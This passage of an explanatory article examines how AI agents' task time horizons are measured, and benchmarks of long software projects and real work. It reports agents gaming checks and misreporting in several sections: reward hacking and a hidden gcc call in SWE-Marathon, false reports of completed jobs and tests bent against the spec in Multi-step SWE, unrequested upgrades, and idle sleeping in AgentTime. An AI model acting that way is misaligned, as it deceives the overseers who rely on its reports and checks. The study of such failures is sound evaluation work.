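Witkin also objects to the pay. Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they made more money by working slowly. METR tried to counter this with two bonuses. Anyone who completed a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person got a bonus of their full rate multiplied by that average.

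Suppose the rate is $75 an hour and the average time is two hours. The bonus for being fastest is $150, which is worth an average of $50 to each of three evenly matched people. Dragging the task out for an extra hour earns a certain $75, but this is a reason to work slowly only if there is no other work. If METR has another task waiting, that hour would earn $75 there too, plus a chance of another bonus. Witkin doesn't estimate how much the pay lengthened the times.

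### Newcomers and insiders

In the web shop, a newcomer might need four hours for the repair because they first have to find the old invoice correction, while the person who wrote it might need only one hour. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

Some of a newcomer's time has little to do with the task. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port.

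Witkin concludes that METR's human times are inflated, and METR agrees that they are probably longer than an expert would need. They disagree about whom to compare the agent with. Witkin prefers an insider, who already knows the project, because employers mostly give people work they know how to do. METR prefers a newcomer because the agent hasn't seen the project before either. Comparing the agent with a newcomer is fairer, but an employer deciding whether to replace an insider needs to know how long the insider takes.

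### Failed attempts and guessed times

METR bases a task's human time on successful attempts alone. Kwa explains that the people attempting the tasks often failed for irrelevant reasons, so an attempt abandoned after three hours is poor evidence that the task takes longer than three hours.

However, leaving out failures can make difficult tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that baseliners could drop tasks they were making no progress on, and that METR mostly stopped them after eight hours. Suppose one task takes people from one to 10 hours and another takes from one to 100, with every length equally likely. Only people who need less than eight hours succeed, so both tasks get a human time of about four hours. Without the cutoff, the second task would get about 38 hours. Only the failure rate, 22% on the first task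 and 93% on the second, shows the difference.

When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account in a November 2026 reanalysis, models' horizons rose by 28–47%. Ignoring those attempts therefore makes horizons too short, while the baseliners' lack of context makes them too long.

METR estimates the length of tasks that nobody completed, which include 26 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1. The HCAST contributor had to recruit a tester, whose reported hours became METR's main evidence for the length of the contributor's task. METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest but distrusts the arrangement. METR's data also lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours.

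Even so, the trend barely changed when the contributor removed every estimated task. This is probably because the models of early 2025 failed most of those tasks, so the exact task lengths made little difference. The lengths matter more now that models complete such tasks.

In a METR (2026) analysis, Alexander Barry estimated that about 80% of times from single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging three attempts would reduce the first factor to about 1.8. Random errors still bias the top of the scale, because the longest recorded times tend to be too long.

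### Comparing models with people who also fail

People fail long tasks too, so there is no obvious reason to require a 50% success rate from a model. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining a model's time horizon relative to human performance. It fits a second curve to the human baseliners' success rates and finds the longest task length at which the model succeeds more often than they do.

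The baseliners' success curve falls to 22% at 16 hours. GPT-5's curve crosses it at 4.5 hours, where both succeed about 36% of the time, although GPT-5's 50% horizon is only 2 hours and 17 minutes. Horizons measured by this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The crossing point is very sensitive to the slopes of the two curves. If *x* is log₂ of the task length, the log odds of success are *α*ₘ − *β*ₘ*x* for the model and *α*ₕ − *β*ₕ*x* for people. They are equal at

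*x* = (*α*ₘ − *α*ₕ) / (*β*ₘ − *β*ₕ).

As the model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon becomes enormous. Claude Opus 4.5's slope had roughly caught up with the human slope, and a discussion of the measure is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. That is about 840,000 years, far longer than any task that people or models have attempted.

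METR considers its baseliners' success rates a weak standard because the baseliners had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The proposal therefore includes dates for stronger hypothetical baseliners, whose success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. The middle column below applies the same change to GPT-5's curve, holding human success on one-minute tasks fixed.

| Human success at 16 hours | GPT-5's human-relative horizon | Projected date when models beat people at every length |
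|---|---|---|
| 22% (measured) | 4.5 hours | September 2026 |
| 50% | about 25 minutes | December 2026 |
| 80% | about 10 minutes | April 2027 |

Better baseliners would cut GPT-5's horizon by a factor of 10 or more but delay the projected date by only a few months. The proposal's author concedes that the horizons are quite sensitive to the baseliners and puts more weight on the date. However, projecting the date requires assuming that the horizon will reach infinity at a particular time, and the statistical support for that assumption depends on which models are analyzed.

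The first projected date has passed, but the projection can only have come true for some kinds of work, because in November Kinniment and colleagues reported weak results on judgment-heavy tasks.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's logistic one. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human time. Its chance of success then halves over every stretch of a certain length, just as a radioactive material loses half its atoms in every half-life. That length is the 50% horizon, so the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

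*p* = 0.5^(*t*/T₅₀).

This is the formula for independent errors from the puzzle experiments, with minutes in place of steps. Its only measured input is T₅₀. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *t* = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32 × T₅₀. For GPT-5, that is 44 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 25.

The Weibull curve is a more flexible version of Ord's model that raises *t*/T₅₀ to a power *k*, so *p* = 0.5^((*t*/T₅₀)^*k*). In Ord's model, *k* is 1. To match GPT-5's horizons at both 50% and 80%, *k* has to be about 0.67, which means the chance of failure per minute is lower on longer tasks.

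| Human time | Half-life model | Weibull curve | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 67% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 37% | 39% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 0.0005% | 0.9% | 9% |

The 25-minute figure comes from the logistic curve rather than a direct count, so it isn't decisive evidence against the half-life model. METR fits only two parameters per AI model, so an AI model's 80% horizon isn't independent of its 50% horizon. In Barry's tests on recent AI models, other reasonable curves made 80% horizons up to twice as long.

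A better reason to doubt a constant failure rate is that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task of about two hours, six attempts at one task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. In METR's tests, its attempts all succeeded or all failed on about two thirds of tasks near that length. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, while a logistic curve with independent attempts would predict about 60%.

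Such differences could produce a curve like METR's even if the half-life model held for each task separately. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and the other half had one of 10 hours, the agent's 50% horizon would be about 97 minutes. It would succeed on 29% of eight-hour tasks, with nearly all the successes in the 10-hour group, while a single half-life of 97 minutes would predict 3%.

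In Barry's tests, the logistic and Weibull curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well. But their predictions for GPT-5 on tasks that take people a working week differ tenfold, and TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours that could show which is closer.

### How far one model's horizon can change

Barry's main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure in March 2026. Every row of the table except the second makes a change to the analysis that could be reasonable. The second row tests how much easy tasks affect the curve.

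| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | 12 hours |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Using only private tasks and correcting the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

A model's 50% time horizon can shrink when its results on very short tasks improve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope gentler. This moves the 50% point out to longer task lengths, where there are few tasks to constrain it. With perfect scores on short tasks, the curve can fall more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length.

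To correct for errors in the human times, Barry added more random error to them, measured how much the horizon grew, and extended that trend backward to estimate the horizon with no error. The estimate is uncertain because adding about as much error as the data already contains sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

METR also found a mistake in its method. Until March 2026, its software contained a term that made every curve too shallow. Removing the term cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

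Most of these alternatives lower the horizons of recent models. The lowest figure in the table is still just inside METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which starts at 5.3 hours. The interval is wide mainly because the result depends so much on which tasks are in the suite, which Barry considers a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

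METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve that relates human time to difficulty.

The curve is close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for a model than a three-minute one. This may be partly because people spend much of a short task reading instructions and working out how to submit, which adds minutes to the human time without making the task harder for a model.

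The flat stretch matters most for models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. The new method changes those horizons considerably, moving some outside METR's confidence intervals. A model's horizon can double several times across this range with little improvement in ability. A trend that starts with GPT-4, such as the one behind the 131-day doubling time on TH1.1, therefore includes some unusually easy doublings.

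For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, it matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to track a real improvement in ability, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours, where METR's older tasks end.

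### Witkin's other objections

METR did not comment on Witkin's critique before publication, but its researchers have addressed most of the points elsewhere.

One objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges in its original paper that few of them penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource, and that none involve other agents. METR also rated the tasks for 16 signs of messiness, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR agrees that agents do worse on messy tasks, and has found that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The tasks' lack of realism limits what the horizon can predict about real jobs, but it doesn't show that METR measured performance on them wrongly. The 30% figure is also from early 2025, when the best horizon was about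 an hour.

Witkin also suspects that some models had seen the answers, since about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. When the HCAST contributor reran the analysis on private tasks alone, the projected date for month-long tasks moved to 2039. METR's researchers replied that the rerun used only 32 of the 170 tasks and left out all the very short ones needed to measure early models. With the short tasks restored, the delay shrank to half a year on the full trend, or about two years on the trend since GPT-4o.

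Removing the public tasks from TH1.1 changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6 is the exception, mostly because it did so well on the public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimization. So memorized answers probably didn't create the trend, though METR can't rule out that a solution leaked without its knowledge.

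Witkin correctly objects that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals for model horizons widened by only 14%. An error shared by all the human times would be more serious. If all the baseliners were as slow or as fast as individual baseliners sometimes are, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time would barely change.

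The most important objection for forecasts is that the errors in the human times may vary with task length. Suppose the times for long tasks are five times too long and those for short tasks are correct. On the original trend from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon would then have grown from two seconds to 12 minutes instead of an hour. Growth would still be exponential and fast, but the doubling time would be about 264 days instead of 207.

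The same error would affect the recent trend more, because that trend covers a smaller range. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the TH1.1 horizon rose from 3.6 minutes to 320, or about 6.5 doublings. A fivefold error at the top of that range would remove 2.3 of those doublings and lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to about 204, which would erase the apparent acceleration. Kwa, crediting METR's Tom Cunningham, accepts that because most long tasks have no measured times, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

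Growth might also be faster than measured. If time spent reading instructions inflates the human times for short tasks, older models' measured horizons are too long. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the human times for long tasks are shorter than other baseliners would have needed. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

Defenders of the graph point out that tests in other fields also show horizons growing exponentially. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin argues that those tests share many of the faults of METR's. Many use guessed human times, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. If the tests share these faults, their agreement is weaker evidence for the trend than it appears.

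### Which claims survive

In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher ranked the claims in METR's paper by confidence, and later evidence supports the ranking. The researcher was most confident that there is an exponential trend on METR's tasks, less confident in the doubling time, less still in the exact horizons, and least confident in how far any of this applies to real software work.

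The exponential trend has held up well under reanalysis. ErnestScribbler, Nguyen and Fithian, and the HCAST contributor each changed the analysis in a different way, and all still found growth. The long-run doubling time of about seven months is fairly secure, but the faster recent rates depend more on guessed human times.

Exact horizons are much less reliable. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes when Kwa wrote the January note, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A 10% or 20% lead over another model therefore means very little. Adding tasks in TH1.1 narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but the upper end was still more than twice the estimate. Barry's tests and those of Nguyen and Fithian cover only these older tasks, so they can't show how much the 27-hour figure from TH2 would change under a different analysis.

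Evidence from SWE-Lancer, a test made from freelance programming jobs, also suggests that human time doesn't predict success on every kind of software work. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and a model's success rate. Kwa doesn't know why the usual pattern didn't hold.

Forecasts of very long horizons also require an assumption about the future shape of the trend. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable trends to the TH1.1 results. The trends fit the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model includes a parameter for how quickly successive doublings get easier. Changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028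 to 2050.

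## Projects that last days or weeks

METR's older task suites contain no tasks longer than 30 hours, so they can't show how agents do on projects that would take a person weeks. Other researchers have given agents such projects, but they usually estimate the human time instead of measuring it. A single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, so each test has few tasks.

### Twenty large software projects

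In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 projects, estimating that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Most involve rebuilding existing software, such as Slack or Excel. The agents had two to ten hours, depending on the project, and were not told the limit. Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted every project five times, for a total of 1,300 runs that used an average of 27.2 million tokens each.

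One project is to use the language Rust to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The agent may use gcc, a standard C compiler, only for the final steps that turn its output into a runnable program. It gets about 780 test programs to try, and the final check adds a hidden set, for about 900 in all. Every program has to behave as it does when gcc compiles it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero after submitting a final version that passed 778 of the 780 visible tests.

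No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs, partly because of this all-or-nothing rule. In a conference talk, also called *SWE-Marathon*, Desai (2026) put the best result at 26%, for Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code scaffold. The success rate understates how much the agents built, since a compiler that fails two of 780 tests is still a large piece of working software. Other benchmarks give partial credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks of up to 20 hours, each scored from 0 to 100%.

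Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failed runs from ten of the projects. In 42% the software didn't work, and in 31% the agent ran out of time. All but two of the runs showed some weakness in how the agent had tested its work. One agent's own tests produced 34,212 passes and no failures, but its test program had silently accepted inputs it should have rejected.

In 13.8% of all runs, the agent took at least one step toward reward hacking, such as looking for the hidden answers. In 10.2%, it submitted work that contained a way around the checker. The checks caught all of these submissions, so none counted as a success. In the compiler project, a Gemini model wrote a Rust program that secretly called gcc to do the compiling. The checker detected this by recording which other programs the compiler started.

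The audit found that GPT-5.5 submitted work that involved cheating in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The true rates may be higher, because the audit could find only cheating that left a trace. Cheating used 5–45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same project.

Later scores are much higher, but not only because models improved. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reported in the model card *Kimi K3* that its own model scored 42%, Opus 4.8 40% and GPT-5.6 Sol 39%. Opus 4.8 had earlier scored 26% in the same scaffold, but Moonshot used a later version of the tasks and adjusted some of them for a different chip. Kimi K3's two-point lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore more informative than the rise from 26% to 42%.

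### Building on their own work

SWE-Marathon grades a project once, at the end, but real software keeps changing after the first version. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests how agents handle those changes with 69 chains of 5 to 15 jobs, allowing two to four hours for each job. Each job starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, and the agent completes the chain only if it passes every job. In one chain, the agent writes a Java program that runs Lua 5.1 code, then updates it for each later version of Lua up to 5.5.

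| Model | Jobs passed | Chains completed | Chains completed at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

If Opus 5.5 had a 56.8% chance of passing each job regardless of the others, it would complete a typical chain of eight jobs about 1% of the time (0.568⁸ ≈ 0.011). It completed chains far more often than that, so its successes must cluster in particular chains. Across all nine models tested, agents passed 70% of the jobs that followed a pass and 14% of those that followed a failure.

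Early mistakes may have spoiled the later jobs, or some chains may be hard throughout. Starting each job from a correct solution to the earlier ones would help separate these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues leave that to future work. Most failures came early. Opus 5.5 still had a perfect record in 55% of runs in the first fifth of the chain and in 19% in the last fifth. The largest drop came between the first fifth and the second.

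Lack of time caused few of the failures, since only 12% of failed jobs came within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed jobs, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Of all the jobs that Opus 5.5 reported this way, 26% had failed, compared with 82% for Grok 4.7.

### Projects that agents carried through

Agents have also built very large programs. Cotra lists a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a giant game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured time horizons. In March 2026, when METR's estimate of the leading model's time horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks.

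People have done much of the difficult work on such projects before an agent starts. An agent writing a C compiler has a detailed specification, large collections of test programs and working compilers to compare against, and an agent porting a game has the original. The agent can therefore check its work without asking anybody, and it seldom has to decide what the program should do. But people still had to choose the project and set up the agents. According to Desai, a team of agents built Anthropic's compiler. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also used agents to rebuild the web framework Next.js "completely hands-off", according to the talk.

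Companies choose which of these projects to publicize, so the examples don't show how often similar attempts fail. SWE-Marathon began as an effort to turn such case studies into repeatable tests, and it includes versions of the compiler and Next.js projects. Its agents had at most ten hours and got no credit for near misses, so their failures don't contradict the companies' accounts.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, tests tightly specified projects more systematically. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code (O'Connell, 2026, *MirrorCode*). The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on hidden tests. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to bioinformatics software.

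According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, a single run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600. Many other coding tests cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 led at the time with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. These runs show that an agent can keep working for weeks and that models can rebuild many complete programs. Unlike the chains in Multi-step SWE, they don't test whether an agent can cope when a customer changes the requirements halfway through.

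### Working past the context window

Models can also fail at simple work if it lasts long enough. Wang and colleagues report that in the original tests on Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, every model had some runs that derailed. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck repeating themselves. An agent that forgets an order on Monday may order the same goods again on Thursday and have no cash left for anything else.

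Keeping the entire history in view is expensive even when it fits. The scaffold normally sends the earlier text to the model again at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the thousandth turn sends a million, and the whole run processes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) ≈ 500 million tokens.

This explains how one SWE-Marathon run reached 877 million tokens. The models wrote about 0.5% of the tokens counted across all the runs, and most of the rest was repeated history. If the scaffold replaced the history with a very short summary every 100 turns, the total in the example would fall to about 50 million.

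It is less clear how much performance suffers when summaries lose details. With one scaffold in SWE-Marathon, agents failed in all 71 runs that used summaries but succeeded in 8.9% of the others. At that rate, about six of the 71 would have succeeded. The summaries may have hurt performance, or agents may need them mostly in long runs that are already going badly.

The Kimi K3 model card comes closer to a controlled comparison. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the model scored 91.2% when its scaffold condensed the history at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% when it could use a million tokens without condensing. Condensing the history therefore doesn't always lower performance, although losing details probably does less harm in a search for one fact than in work on a large program.

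Agents can also keep notes in files. In the web shop, a note such as "the old invoice correction is gone on purpose" would survive any summary, as long as the agent reads the file. Some developers train models to manage their own memory. *SWE-MeM* (2026) gives a model a memory tool and trains it to decide when to use the tool. This method outperformed other memory methods on SWE-bench Verified, but each task in that benchmark is a single repair, not a project lasting weeks.

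Tests are another form of memory, because they show which parts work even when the agent no longer remembers building them. Desai describes a nine-hour run in which the model GLM 5.2 rebuilt Next.js. In the first full test run, none of the 325 tests passed. Over the following hours, the agent worked through the features group by group, testing and debugging as it went.

An agent that relies on tests may miss problems the tests don't cover. In one Multi-step SWE run, Fable 5.1 wrote a program that lays out web pages, and it passed every public test. Only two of those tests covered "floats", elements that text flows around. 22 of the hidden tests did, and the program got the sizes of floats wrong.

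A team of agents can divide a project so that each agent needs only part of the history. MAKER, which solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi, went as far as using a new request for every move, but its researchers had supplied the plan. On most projects, agents also have to agree on how the parts fit together, and if one makes an error, the others may rely on it.

### Where errors enter and what could catch them

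Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, most of them by teams, shows how long such errors can go uncorrected. The original error typically preceded the visible failure by two thirds of the run's length. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error.

The study also assessed which remedies could have addressed each fault. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. More promising remedies included a separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored, a written definition of the task fixed at the start, and checks of the agents' beliefs against the actual state of the files or accounts. In the run where an agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", checking who had received the message would have exposed the mistake, but restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed.

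These are judgments by the AI model that labeled the runs, and nobody tested the remedies by rerunning the agents with them. The runs were also short, typically 33 steps in one large group and 9 in the other, so the study is only indirect evidence about work that lasts for days.

Some failures had little to do with the models' abilities. In 26 of 58 runs by one type of agent team, a provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the scaffold then submitted an answer that no agent had written. These runs would look like failures of reasoning if the test recorded only that the answers were wrong.

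Multi-step SWE, whose jobs take much longer, also points to the value of outside checks. In one chain, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, which changed how the program handled two web requests. In a successful run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the program with the original, noticed the difference and reversed it. By contrast, Qwen 3.8 Max changed a mail command to pass a test it had written, even though the official specification in its workspace contradicted the test. An agent's own tests can repeat its misunderstanding, so writing more of them doesn't help.

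### Keeping to a requested working time

An agent asked to spend all night improving a program has to keep working after it has a version that seems good enough. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents do this. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, removed the time limits and told each agent to work for a full period, such as 20 minutes. Each agent attempted every task three times, with a different requested period each time, and could check a clock.

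| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which running time missed the request | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. When asked to work for the longest period tested on each task, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after less than a third of that period. It followed the requested time more closely on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On those tasks, it worked about 8.5 times longer when the requested time was 16 times longer. On a smaller set of tasks, most of the gap between Fable and Astra remained when each model ran in the other's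 scaffold, so the difference lies mainly in the models.

An agent can run for the right length of time without working throughout. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep. Only four of the 222 tasks had requested times longer than about eight hours, so the evidence is much stronger for work lasting an afternoon than for work lasting a week.

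### Are long projects bundles of shorter tasks?

If people can split a year-long project into two-week pieces, an agent may never need a year-long horizon to complete it. Cotra develops this argument by comparing tasks of different lengths. An hour of debugging, like the web shop repair, is a job for one person. Even a simple game that takes a day to write is hard to split, because its rules, graphics and controls constantly affect each other.

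Writing down a design and dividing the work into parts may help with a month-long project. For example, different people can build a shop's checkout and its inventory system at the same time. Projects that take years of labor almost always consist of smaller milestones. Cotra suggests that most large software projects may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

In the extreme version of this argument, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Some agents would work as managers, spending their working week dividing up the project, and others would complete the pieces. All would keep records good enough that no agent had to understand the whole project.

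Current models are well short of that threshold. If "consistently" means 80% of the time, and the 50% horizon is still four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, agents would need a 50% horizon of 320 to 480 hours. That is about four doublings beyond the 27 hours METR measured in November 2026. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach that range around the start of 2028.

Cotra thinks the extreme version probably won't fully work. Even on a well-organized project, people benefit from understanding the bigger picture, much of which is never written down. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that workers without that understanding could complete it might take two months. The manager would then need a horizon far beyond 80 hours. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write much more documentation than a human team would, so Cotra thinks the approach might work for a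 surprisingly large class of software projects.

The scheme also requires managers to know which pieces are finished, and Multi-step SWE suggests that this is a serious weakness. If a manager accepted ten reports of complete work from Opus 5.5, each with a 26% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were right would be about 5% (0.74¹⁰), assuming independent errors. With reliable checks, the manager could send failed pieces back, so errors would delay the project instead of breaking it. Such checks are easier to build for a compiler than for a product whose users haven't decided what they want.

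If long projects do split this well, the hours one person would need may be a poor measure of their difficulty. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed instead using the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year but a large team three weeks would count as three weeks long.

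## Success rates in real research and engineering work

METR's tests and the long software projects clearly define what counts as finished. Employees who give a job to an agent often haven't worked that out, and sometimes the job can't be done. Companies' records of such work are the most direct evidence of how much an agent can take over, but they are harder to interpret than test results because nobody controls which jobs people delegate.

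### OpenAI's record of delegated research

The most detailed public record is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). The company estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human intervention, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Those human times were also estimated, not measured.

In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

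METR's logistic curve can turn these rates into rough time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two groups are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In October, the log odds of success fell over that doubling from log(0.46/0.54) ≈ −0.16 to log(0.35/0.65) ≈ −0.62, so *β* is about 0.46. The 50% time horizon is 0.16/0.46 ≈ 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

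| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon in October is close to GPT-5's on METR's tests 14 months earlier. It implies that the horizon has doubled about every five months since March, compared with every 3.6 months on TH2. The 80% horizon seems to have hardly changed, but it is extrapolated to a length far below that of the shortest tasks in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 37% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would fall from 16 minutes to under 10, while the 50% horizon would fall by only seven minutes.

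Success depended even more on the kind of work than on its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. The difference was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two groups of task lengths. Some of it may come from length, if the coding tasks were longer. But monitoring is also a more limited job, since the agent has to notice problems without building anything.

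Agents can be useful even if they rarely finish tasks unaided. An agent that does most of a four-hour job and then needs one correction hasn't finished it unaided, but it may have saved the researcher hours of work. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep the best coding agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices.

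### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI senior researcher Anson Ho gave models some of his own work tasks, and they failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to tasks the organization does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

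In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including two newer ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models met the standard for a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

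Models can average 82% and still finish no jobs because some requirements matter more than others. A research report can have correct calculations, clear charts and proper references and still leave out the main finding. The models had difficulty identifying key findings, reused existing ideas and tended to stick with their first attempt. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who wants agents to check each other's work.

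### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues had anticipated part of this gap when they rated their longer tasks for signs of messiness, such as a situation that changes while the agent works. The tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Among tasks that took people equally long, each additional point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If that pattern continued, the success rate on a research paper would be roughly 50 percentage points or more below that on a typical METR task of the same length. The decline can't stay linear that far, since success rates can't fall below zero, but the rate would clearly be lower. The researchers also found that models were improving about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the rest. Messiness might therefore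 keep AI performance on real work some years behind benchmark performance without slowing its improvement.

The growth rates may not stay so similar. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted with reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test whose set-up has not been a focus of that training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check.

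### Code that passes its tests

Even in programming, work that passes the tests may not be good enough to use. Suppose an agent fixes a rounding error in a web shop by adding a second copy of the discount code. All the tests pass, and customers pay the right price. The shop's programmer would still reject the fix, because someone would have to update both copies whenever a discount changes.

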